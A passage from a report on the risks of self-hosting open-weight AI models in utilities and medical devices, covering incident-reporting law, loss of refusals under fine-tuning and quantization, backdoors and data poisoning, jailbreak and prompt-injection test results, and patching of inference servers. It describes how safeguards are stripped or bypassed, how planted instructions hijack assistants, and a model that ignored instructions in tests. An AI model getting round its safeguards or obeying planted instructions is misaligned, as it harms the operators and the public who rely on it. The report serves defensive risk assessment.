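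Medical device law is stricter. A manufacturer must generally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if nobody attacked the device. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. If the discharge-summary software left out a warning about kidney function and a patient was seriously hurt, its maker would have to report the case wherever the model ran. But the maker would have to hear about the case first, and a hospital with a fully isolated server would have to send it the details.

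The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to report AI failures, but the duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. An assistant that finds pages in a manual is probably outside that category. One that recommends protection settings is harder to classify, since a bad recommendation could endanger people or equipment.

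High-risk systems must record events automatically. The company that sells the system and the operator that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The model provider's zero data retention would not remove this duty, because the relay maker or the utility would need its own record. Privacy officers may object to keeping chats that long, and the Bonn hospital, for example, capped their storage at 30 days. An operator that has to meet the logging duty and protect privacy might keep technical event records for longer than the conversations.

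The Act calls the company that sells an AI system under its own name the "provider". Here that would be the relay maker, even if another company ran the model. If a high-risk assistant led directly or indirectly to a serious incident, even without an intrusion, the German utility would have to tell the relay maker immediately, and the relay maker would have to report it to the national authority. The relay maker would usually have 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ended after an hour might not count as irreversible, but serious damage to property would still make it a serious incident.

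These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for critical infrastructure. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the EU's member governments later settled on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the relay maker has another year to prepare. Its German customer may have a reporting duty before then under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so a model error that seriously disrupted supply could qualify even if no attacker was involved.

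Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under the AI Act to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. This duty also covers open-weight models, but developers can report only the incidents they know about. If a downloaded model caused an accident at the German utility, the model's developer would probably not find out unless the utility or the relay maker chose to report it to them.

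## What happens to a model's safeguards when the vendor holds the weights?

A vendor that downloads a model gets the refusals its developer trained into the weights, but not the filters that surround a hosted model. The vendor can then weaken those refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model. In recent tests, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests often answered a fifth or more of them after a short round of fine-tuning on harmless data. This matters less for a maintenance assistant, because general refusals have little to do with relays. The assistant's resistance to instructions hidden in documents is probably more important.

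### Trained refusals and outside filters

The filters around a hosted model can add a lot of protection. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic ran thousands of machine-written attempts to get around a Claude model's safeguards. About 86% succeeded against the model's trained refusals alone, compared with 4.4% when classifiers also checked the prompts and answers. The classifiers added about 24% to the computing required and caused slightly more refusals of ordinary requests. The difference in success rates is large enough to take seriously, even though Anthropic was testing its own product.

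The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that tests leading models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, much as a vendor would. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, which CAISI tested with their filters switched on. This is a fair comparison of what customers get, but GLM-5.2's lack of filters may explain the result as much as weaker training does.

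Deliberately removing a model's refusals is cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer model, at a few thousand dollars of computing. A dishonest administrator at the relay maker might do this, or replace the approved model file with a copy without refusals that someone else has published. A hash check each time the server starts would reveal the replacement, unless the administrator could also change the check.

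### Fine-tuning on harmless data

An honest vendor is more likely to weaken a model's safeguards by accident than on purpose. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could weaken safeguards, though less than malicious training did. It reported this for both Meta's downloadable Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. Leaving the weights with a provider therefore doesn't prevent the loss, although the provider's filters can still catch some requests that the weakened model would answer.

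The most detailed recent measurements come from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most versions used LoRA and only 1,600 training examples. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and measured the share it answered. That share rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

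The table gives results for five of the models. Each had 15 LoRA versions, made from five datasets with three random starting points each.

| Model | Harmful requests answered before fine-tuning | Versions with a rise of at least ten points | Harmful requests answered by those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
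| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |

The type of data made a large difference. Three of the datasets contained general instructions and answers, including one about programming. Across the seven models in the main experiment, training on them weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions. The other two datasets contained school maths problems and medical exam questions. Training on those weakened refusals in only three of 42 versions, all of them OLMo models trained on the maths problems.

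That is mildly reassuring for the maker of the discharge-summary software, whose training data would be narrow and medical. The relay maker has more reason to worry if it trains its assistant on thousands of varied questions from technicians, each with a helpful answer, because that data will look more like the general instruction sets.

However, a vendor can't predict from the type of training data alone whether a model's safeguards will hold. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same maths problems substantially weakened the safeguards of Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Cao and colleagues found almost no loss. Different training settings may explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues also found that repeating a run with the same model and data but a new random starting point typically changed the share of harmful requests answered by about five percentage points, and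 once by 26. A vendor therefore has to test its assistant each time it retrains it.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, and then applied them to the fine-tuned versions. When the probes read activity from the end of the request, they were still at least 97.7% accurate in every version. When they read activity from just before the answer began, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. Those versions still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it had less influence on the answer.

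*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method and argues that this is why lost refusals can often be recovered. *Q-realign* (2026) instead attributes the loss to damage to the model's internal separation of safe from unsafe requests. The work of Cao and colleagues may explain the disagreement, because someone who looked only at the point just before the answer would see such damage.

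A self-hosting vendor could use this finding because it can read its model's internal activity, which API customers normally can't. It could run a probe on every request as an alarm that takes little compute. The probe would need training on examples from the vendor's own field, since the tested probes did less well on requests from unfamiliar sources and weren't trained to recognise substation sabotage.

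If the relay maker used LoRA and finds that its add-on has weakened the model's refusals, it can remove the add-on and go back to the model it downloaded. It can also avoid the problem by putting manual pages in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

### Compressing the model to fit

Many vendors compress a model to fit their hardware, as the Bonn hospital did. At four bits, the software rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its usual size. Vendors usually check that the smaller model still scores well on ordinary tasks, but they are less likely to check whether it still refuses the requests the original refused.

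Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies and found that compression weakened refusals in one, strengthened them in another, and did not significantly change the third. When the test made each reply begin cooperatively, the compressed Qwen model produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. The compressed Llama model complied with 34.8% of 400 manipulative prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled manipulation.

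The method of compression mattered as well as the number of bits. In Kaya's study, the widely used Q4_K_M format did not significantly change either the Qwen or the Llama model, although another format of the same size did change Qwen. The 8-bit copies showed no significant shift. Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar in which refusal rates moved by up to 57 points in some compressed models, but by no more than three in any Q4_K_M copy.

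These models had only three or four billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But they suggest that a relay maker with enough memory should prefer eight bits to four, and should test the file it will ship. CAISI, for example, tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, so a vendor that compresses the model to four bits can't assume that the safeguard results still hold. The agency checked its 8-bit version against the developer's published science and maths scores, but that check would not reveal a change in refusals.

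### When a vendor wants fewer refusals

Some refusals are mistakes. Before testing a relay, a technician often has to block its trip output so that the test current doesn't open a live breaker. The technician may ask, "How do I stop this relay from tripping?", which is an ordinary question that a saboteur could also ask. Nuclear maintenance workers have similar questions about bypassing an interlock for a scheduled test. Security staff need help with real attack code, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

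Researchers call this over-refusal. A common test, XSTest, consists of 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words, as in a question about how to "kill" a computer process. In the original 2023 study by Röttger and colleagues, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. That model is long out of date, and the prompts come from everyday life, not control rooms. To measure its own model's refusal rate, a vendor will have to write a few hundred questions with its technicians and count the refusals.

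A provider can deal with over-refusal by checking who the customer is. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Anthropic does this with Mythos, which lacks Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. A large utility may pass the vetting, but a small supplier might not be invited to apply. Self-hosting gives that supplier another way to get useful answers.

Training the model to answer the questions it wrongly refuses may weaken its safeguards more than ordinary fine-tuning does. In earlier work by He and colleagues, harmless examples weakened safeguards when their internal representation resembled that of harmful ones, and a question about disabling a relay probably falls into that group. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies this directly by training models to answer harmless requests they had refused and examining when the change spreads to harmful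 requests. Until those conditions are better understood, the relay maker would do better to choose a model that refuses less in its field, or to state in the prompt that the user is an authorised technician with a work order. The software should take that information from the utility's records rather than from the user, because an insider could type the same claim.

### Defences and their limits

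The simplest protection during fine-tuning is to include examples of good refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made the model much safer, but too many made it refuse harmless requests. *RefusalGuard* instead limits how far fine-tuning can alter the internal structure behind refusals, and reports that this preserved safety much better than standard LoRA with little loss of maths ability. *Q-realign* restores refusals during compression, which suits a vendor that has to compress the model anyway. These methods help a vendor that wants to keep the safeguards, as the relay maker does.

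Safeguards are much harder to protect from someone who wants to remove them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) presented a training method meant to withstand hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then found that modest changes to the attack, such as a different random starting point, could defeat the method.

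Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, at least for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without text useful for biological weapons (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood, and their other abilities did not suffer. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work in which compression alone brought back up to 83% of the sensitive information supposedly removed from a model.

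Data filtering would do little for the relay maker. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and the maintenance assistant works by receiving information that way. A developer also can't filter out knowledge of how to defeat a relay without filtering out much of what a technician needs to know.

Guard models, which are separate classifiers that check prompts and answers, can restore part of the safety layer a vendor loses by self-hosting. Several, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are free to download.

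Automated checkers miss some harmful requests and replies. In Kaya's study, a language model judged 21.1% of Qwen's replies harmful, while human labels implied a rate of 38.3%, mostly because the two treated unfinished replies differently. A general guard model is also unlikely to flag a polite request for every diagram of one substation. The relay maker would benefit more from a few rules of its own, such as refusing to retrieve diagrams for a site where the technician has no open work order. Fine-tuning and compression can't weaken such a rule because it doesn't depend on the language model.

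### Faults that arrive with the weights

A downloaded model can also have faults from the start. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the best public evidence, although the agency belongs to a government that wants American models to win. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found serious faults. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) reports the most relevant figure, that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* adds that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American ones.

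Political bias is a small problem for a relay assistant, and it can depend on the language. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Hijacking is a serious problem because the assistant will read documents that other people wrote.

Newer Chinese models seem to resist hijacking better. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office where emails, calendar entries and documents contained hidden instructions. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI's automated system for inventing new attacks eventually succeeded, after more attempts than it needed against other open-weight models but fewer than against closed American ones. A vendor that rejects every Chinese model because of DeepSeek's results in 2025 is relying on old evidence, though it may still have to reject them because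 of their origin.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and known tricks for getting around its safeguards tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent such help when nobody states a malicious purpose. An insider who knew this might therefore get help by not stating one.

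Models have become more capable since then. CAISI scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32% on a test of building such attacks, against 21% for GLM-5.2. The agency's newest assessment of a Chinese model, published on 17 September, found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. The security firm Irregular separately found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

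The relay maker can avoid much of this by choosing a weaker model. A small model that finds manual pages well but can't build an attack on a substation's network gives an insider little to misuse, whether or not it refuses. This limit is probably a more dependable safeguard than any refusal, and the smaller model is cheaper to run.

Someone could also deliberately plant a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a particular phrase appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many poisoned training documents this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), using models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

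The planted behaviour was only to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. Training a model to give plausible but wrong relay settings may be harder, and later training might remove that behaviour. The result also applies to closed models, because their developers collect text from much the same internet. An attacker who can edit the relay maker's repair records has an easier route, since one false page in the assistant's document store could produce a wrong answer the same day.

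### What inspection can find

A vendor that has the weights can confirm that the file is the one the developer published, check that the format can't run hidden code, and compare the weights with those of known models. This comparison may show that a renamed model came from DeepSeek or Qwen, which helps with bans based on origin. These checks don't reveal how the model will behave after a trigger phrase that nobody has thought to try, and having the weights doesn't mean the vendor can work that out by reading them.

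Inspection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no feasible amount of testing will find. For some simple kinds of network, even someone with full access to the weights can't detect it. The proof doesn't fully cover today's language models, but it rules out any general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor.

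Monitoring a model while it runs is more promising. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) reported that probes on a model's internal activations could predict almost perfectly when a model with a deliberately planted backdoor was about to misbehave. Backdoors from other sources may look different inside the model. The method also works only once the trigger has appeared, so it could block a bad answer in service but not certify a model before purchase.

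Compression complicates testing further. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behaved well at full precision but misbehaved after quantization. A vendor that tests the original download and then ships a compressed copy could miss such a fault.

### What the relay assistant stands to lose

Losing the safeguards matters least for wrong answers, since neither refusals nor filters would catch a wrong relay setting. Data leaks depend mainly on the network and the access controls around the server. Safeguards would matter for leaks only if the assistant could send messages or open outside connections, because a hijacked assistant might then send out the diagrams itself.

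A model's safeguards matter more for insider misuse than for some other risks. A hosted provider's filters would probably catch a request for attack code, while a self-hosted model with weakened refusals might answer it. Neither the provider's filters nor the model's refusals would reliably catch a request that looks like routine work.

The greatest concern is that an outsider will hide instructions in a document. The relay maker loses any filter against hijacking that a provider would have run, and its fine-tuning may also change how the model treats such instructions. Cao and colleagues measured answers to harmful requests, which is a different behaviour, so their figures don't establish whether fine-tuning has this effect. The company would have to test for hijacking separately by planting false instructions in its own manuals and event records.

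It can run both tests on the original model and on the finished version, and compare the results request by request. Individual answers will change even when overall safety has not. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit compression changed the label on 3% to 10% of replies without significantly changing the overall rate. What matters is whether the changes go mostly in one direction. Suppose the original model answers six of 300 misuse requests and the finished version answers 15, with 12 requests changing from refusal to answer and three changing the other way. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 28, so the company should investigate before shipping.

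## How do security fixes and model updates reach self-hosted systems?

A hosted provider can fix its service for all customers at once. A self-hosted system gets a fix only after the original developer, the vendor and the operator have each acted, and a utility can take months to do its part without breaking any rule. Utilities and hospitals have had this problem with software patches for decades, and the software around a model makes it worse because it is new and often has serious flaws. Model weights are a harder case because patching rules and public vulnerability lists were designed for ordinary software.

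### Repairing the server, the filters and the weights

Suppose the relay maker has installed a copy of its assistant at each of five utilities. The company may later have to repair the inference server, the filters or the weights, and each kind of repair involves different work.

The inference server is an ordinary program, and a flaw in it might let an attacker read prompts from its memory or run code on the machine. The maintainers publish a corrected version, and an engineer can usually see which lines of code changed. The new version may still alter the model's answers slightly, so a careful vendor tests it before shipping.

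The filters include any guard model and the relay maker's own rules, such as the one against retrieving diagrams for a site without a work order. The company can rewrite a rule in an afternoon. A bad rule is most likely to do harm by blocking a legitimate question in the middle of a repair. Antivirus updates carry a similar risk. The guidance in NERC's *CIP-007-6*, the grid standard that covers patching, suggests that some workstations may benefit from the latest antivirus update with minimal testing, but that utilities should test thoroughly wherever a false alarm could put equipment out of action. The relay maker could treat filter updates the same way.

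Nobody can reliably fix a fault in a model by editing a few of its weights. The developer usually trains the model further and publishes a new file, in which most of the weights may have changed. Testers can't tell from the weights how the model's behavior differs, so they have to question the model to find out. If the relay maker fine-tuned the old model with LoRA, its add-on may work badly with the new weights, so the company may have to retrain the add-on, compress the result and repeat its tests for misuse and hijacking. If it keeps manual pages in the prompt instead, it avoids the retraining but still has to repeat the tests. In the meantime, the company would probably add a filter, which is quicker but catches only the cases its engineers thought of.

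### From the developer to the substation

Several people can hold up a fix on its way to a utility.

| Stage | Who can stop or delay the fix | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Making it | The model's developer or the server's maintainers | They doubt the report, can't correct the fault or have moved on to a newer version |
| Noticing it | The relay maker's engineers | Nobody watches the project, or the maintainers didn't label the update as a security fix |
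| Adapting and testing it | The relay maker | The add-on needs retraining, or the new version fails a test |
| Evaluating it | The utility's security and compliance staff | They review patches on a fixed cycle or want to run their own tests |
| Installing it | The utility's operations staff | They are waiting for a planned outage or for a storm to pass |

Fixes are most likely to be missed between the developer and the vendor. People can download most open-weight models without telling the developer who they are or what they will build, so the developer can only post a notice and hope they read it. The relay maker has a contract with each utility and can write to all five if it has kept a record of which version each one runs. If its fine-tuned weights count as technical data, export rules may also delay delivery to a site abroad.

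Once the assistant is on an isolated server, the relay maker can't make a utility install anything, just as a developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

Hosting companies also have to patch inference servers, often the same open-source ones that self-hosted systems use. A flaw in a shared service might expose many customers at once, rather than the single utility exposed by a flaw in one substation's server. But a hosting company's specialised team can probably fix the flaw within days.

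### Serious flaws in common inference servers

*ShadowMQ*, by the security software company Oligo, traces one flaw through several of the most widely used servers. In 2024, Oligo's researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for running Llama models, handled network data in a way that could let a stranger run code on the machine. Meta fixed the flaw that October. The researchers then found nearly identical code in products from NVIDIA and Modular and in two open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang. Programmers had copied the code from project to project, and one SGLang file opened with a note that its author had adapted it from vLLM.

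Meta's fix did not automatically reach the other projects to which the flaw had spread. vLLM and NVIDIA dealt with their versions in May 2025 and Modular in June, seven to eight months after Meta. SGLang's fixes were still incomplete when Oligo published its findings, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in November, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable. Oligo has a commercial reason to stress such dangers, but the maintainers' fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real.

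vLLM closed the flaw by making a newer engine the default in place of the vulnerable one. A vendor that had pinned the old engine would probably have had to change engines to get the fix, and then check the assistant's answers again. A company that pins versions to avoid surprises can easily end up with larger and riskier updates, because it skips the small ones.

Attackers can move much faster than this. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that they exploited a flaw in LMDeploy, another inference server, within about 12 hours of the flaw's publication on 21 April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports a time of just under 13 hours and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

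Two weeks later, the security company Cyera announced a worse flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.1. Anyone who could reach an unpatched server could read parts of its memory without logging in, and that memory may hold prompts and other private data. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet.

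*Silent Brothers*, an earlier survey by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found fewer hosts, counting 175,000 that ran Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. A core of 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of the hosts had models that could use tools to run code or call other systems, so an intruder might do more than read prompts. The two counts probably used different methods, so the gap between them does not measure growth.

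Neither count is a good guide to power plants. An internet scan finds only machines that respond to requests from the internet, and The Hacker News (2026) notes that some hosts in the SentinelLABS survey are on home networks. A substation's inference server with no outside connection would not appear in the survey, and the LMDeploy attackers could not have reached it directly. The counts are more relevant to a test server that an engineer at the relay maker set up and forgot about, especially if it holds real diagrams.

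Patrick Miller, the consultant who reviewed the Energy Department's cloud guide, argues in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) that owners of control systems have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move, so they should concentrate on removing those systems from the internet. This is a good argument for running a model on an isolated machine, but the machine still needs patches. NERC's guidance includes standalone systems in its patching rule because someone can still bring malicious code in, deliberately or by accident.

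### The relay maker's patch, with dates

The grid's patching rule, requirement R2 of CIP-007-6, covers high- and medium-impact BES Cyber Systems and certain associated equipment, including other devices inside the same protected network. It would cover an assistant whose server sits inside a medium-impact substation's protected network, as in the example below, but not one on a utility's ordinary office network.

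Under R2, the utility names the sources it will watch for security patches. At least once every 35 calendar days, it evaluates the patches they have released since its last evaluation. Within 35 days of completing each evaluation, it must install each applicable patch, write a dated plan to reduce the risk from leaving it uninstalled, or revise an existing plan. The standard doesn't limit how long a plan can take. According to NERC, a plan may give an event instead of a date, such as the next scheduled outage lasting at least two days. A senior manager or delegate can approve an extension.

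The guidance also allows for patches that a control system vendor has to approve before the utility can use them. The utility could therefore name the relay maker as its patch source instead of Ollama. The first 35 days would then run from the relay maker's approved release, and the weeks the relay maker spent testing would not count toward them.

Suppose the assistant runs on Ollama. The first three dates in the table are real and come from Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. The other dates combine the limits in CIP-007 with invented dates for the relay maker and the utility.

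| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | A researcher reports the flaw to Ollama | Real |
| 25 February | Ollama shares a fix | Real |
| 1 May | The flaw appears in the public list of vulnerabilities | Real |
| 22 May | The relay maker approves the new version | Assumes three weeks of testing |
| 24 June | The utility evaluates the patch | CIP-007 limit, assuming the last evaluation was on 20 May |
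| 29 July | The utility writes a plan to install it at the next outage | CIP-007 limit |
| 10 October | The utility installs it | Assumes an autumn outage |

The utility has complied with R2 throughout, yet it has run a server with a publicly known flaw for 162 days. A fix had existed for 227 days. Attackers started exploiting the LMDeploy flaw in about half a day.

The October date is the weakest assumption. Restarting an assistant that only gives advice doesn't require taking a power line out of service, so a utility could install the patch in May if the relay maker approved it promptly. But if the server is isolated, a technician has to carry the file to the substation, and the utility may prefer to combine that visit with other work. While waiting for the patch, the utility could have removed much of the danger on 1 May by limiting access to the server to the two or three machines that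 need it.

Ollama could have shortened the gap between February and May. On 26 February the researcher warned that releasing a fix without marking it as a security update would leave operators exposed. R2 covers security patches but not purely functional updates, so a utility would have had little reason to evaluate an unmarked release under the rule. An attacker might still have worked out what had changed by comparing the old and new code.

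NERC's *CIP-007-7*, the successor that takes effect in 2028, keeps both 35-day periods. Federal agencies already face some shorter deadlines. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered them to prioritise patches by risk, warning that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. Agencies get between three and 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, depending on whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. CISA encourages other organisations to do the same, but the order does not bind private utilities.

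Authorised clouds will soon have to follow rules that match those for federal agencies. FedRAMP (2026) announced in June that the rules would become mandatory on 7 December 2026, and that clouds not following them after a grace period ending on 7 March 2027 would lose their certification. Under these rules, a provider may reduce the risk from a flaw, for instance by cutting off access from the internet, instead of removing the flaw completely. If the relay maker ran the naval shipyard's assistant on its own hardware, the deadline would be looser, because NIST SP 800-171 requires contractors to correct flaws in a timely manner but doesn't set a number of days.

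### Whether new weights count as a security patch

NERC defines a patch as a fix released to handle a specific vulnerability in a hardware or software product. If a developer announced that new weights stopped a particular kind of hidden instruction from taking over the model, an auditor could reasonably call them a security patch. But developers usually present new weights as a model improved in many areas. A utility could just as reasonably treat such a release as a functional update, which R2 does not cover.

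Often, no fix would be available. A researcher might show that a model obeys instructions hidden in event records, but its developer may have moved on to the next model and publish no correction. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) explains that R2 covers only vulnerabilities that a utility learns about through a released patch. The article still recommends looking for all vulnerabilities, and NERC's guidance describes R2 as intended to manage all known ones. A conscientious utility would follow that advice, but R2 itself would probably not require it to act.

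Suppose the developer publishes improved weights on 1 September 2026. Suppose also that the relay maker needs a week to retrain its add-on and four weeks to test the result, and that the utility then needs three weeks for acceptance tests. The new model is ready on 27 October, 17 days after the autumn outage. If the utility waits for an outage in April 2027, it will have run the older model for about seven months after the developer published the improved weights, and it may have had no deadline under CIP-007.

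The relay maker can settle much of this in its contracts. It could promise to label a new model as a security update whenever it fixes a known flaw that lets attackers hijack the assistant or extract data from it. The utility would then have a clear patch to evaluate and a date to count from.

### No common register of model flaws

The public list in the Ollama example is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), run by the American nonprofit MITRE. It gives each flaw a number that vendors, scanners and regulators can all use. Getting a number can be slow. According to Indusface's timeline, the researcher asked MITRE for one on 2 March and again on 26 March but got no reply. Echo, a company that can also assign numbers, assigned one on 28 April.

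No widely used register tracks flaws in model weights in the same way. CVE can list flaws in AI products, but its entries normally name a product and a range of versions. A vendor may have fine-tuned, compressed and renamed its model, so an entry for the original might not lead an engineer to the copy in a substation. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, and the AI Vulnerability Database catalogues weaknesses in AI systems, but neither is a standard source that grid operators must check.

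A useful entry for a model would identify the exact files affected, list known models derived from it, and include a test that a vendor could run on its own version. The test is particularly important because fine-tuning or compression may have removed the fault or made it worse.

Publishing such tests could also help attackers, though, because copies of open weights may keep a fault for years. With a hosted model, researchers can describe a fault after the provider has repaired it without helping anyone attack the current service. A register's operators could give vendors the details privately before publishing them, as software maintainers often do with serious flaws. But they would first have to find the vendors, and developers of open weights often have no list of the vendors using their models.

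### Patches for medical devices

The US rule on patching medical devices makes the manufacturer responsible. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts devices with a USB or Ethernet port as able to connect, so putting a product on an isolated hospital network probably doesn't exempt its manufacturer.

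Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer must provide patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, it must issue patches as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The law doesn't specify a number of days. Once a patch is available, a hospital may still take weeks to install it.

The manufacturer must also give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in its device. If the discharge-summary software ran on Ollama, this list would have helped its maker see in May that the flaw affected the product. The list is less helpful when one component contains code copied from another. A device that used SGLang would list SGLang but might not mention vLLM, so a warning about vLLM would not have alerted the device's maker to the same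 flaw in SGLang.

Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) notes that some patches may require a report to the FDA, and that a software change may need a new premarket submission. A narrow repair to the inference server would probably not need a new submission, but new weights might. If they did, the device maker would be legally required both to fix a critical fault quickly and to wait for clearance before releasing the fix. A filter that blocks the dangerous output might satisfy both requirements temporarily.

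Morgan Lewis also criticised the FDA's 2025 cybersecurity guidance for not explaining how older devices that nobody can patch could comply. FDA (2026) replaced that guidance in February. A device that runs a self-hosted model could become impossible to patch if its maker pinned it to an inference server that the maintainers later abandoned.

### When waiting is safer

Slow patching is sometimes the right choice. NERC's guidance acknowledges that installing a patch can threaten reliability more than the flaw does, and a utility may postpone changes during high demand or dangerous weather. A rushed model update can be worse than an afternoon without the assistant, because a relay technician can use the manual during an outage but may not notice if an update subtly changes the assistant's advice.

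Fast updates have caused serious accidents in ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airlines. The update was a file of detection rules, which is quite similar to a filter for a language model. Testing CrowdStrike's main software before installing it didn't protect companies, because the rules arrived separately and automatically.

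A hosted model can change in a similar way, as GPT-4o did, and a silent update could break a validated medical device or a utility's tested procedure. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* (2026) points out that such an update may leave no trace in the configuration record a utility keeps under CIP-010. It also reports that FERC staff, in a report on their 2026 audits, found AI tools with capabilities that the utilities' existing reviews had not assessed.

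Delaying new weights is much easier to justify than delaying a patch to the inference server. A server patch usually changes little that a technician would notice, and attackers may start using the flaw it fixes within hours. New weights can change any answer, and many faults in the old weights are dangerous only in particular situations, which a filter can block temporarily. The relay maker could therefore aim to approve urgent server patches within a few days and allow several weeks to approve a new model. It could also install each update at one utility before the other four and keep the previous version on every server, so that a technician can restore it without waiting for someone to bring the file.

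## Can authorised clouds or on-site closed models avoid the trade-off?

An authorised cloud lets a vendor keep the provider's filters and fixes while its data stays in a region with approved staff and security. But the vendor has little more control over changes to the model or its withdrawal than it would with a public API. A closed model on the customer's own site protects the data better, but if the site is isolated, fixes and reports of misuse travel almost as slowly as they do with open weights.

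### Which models the authorised clouds offer

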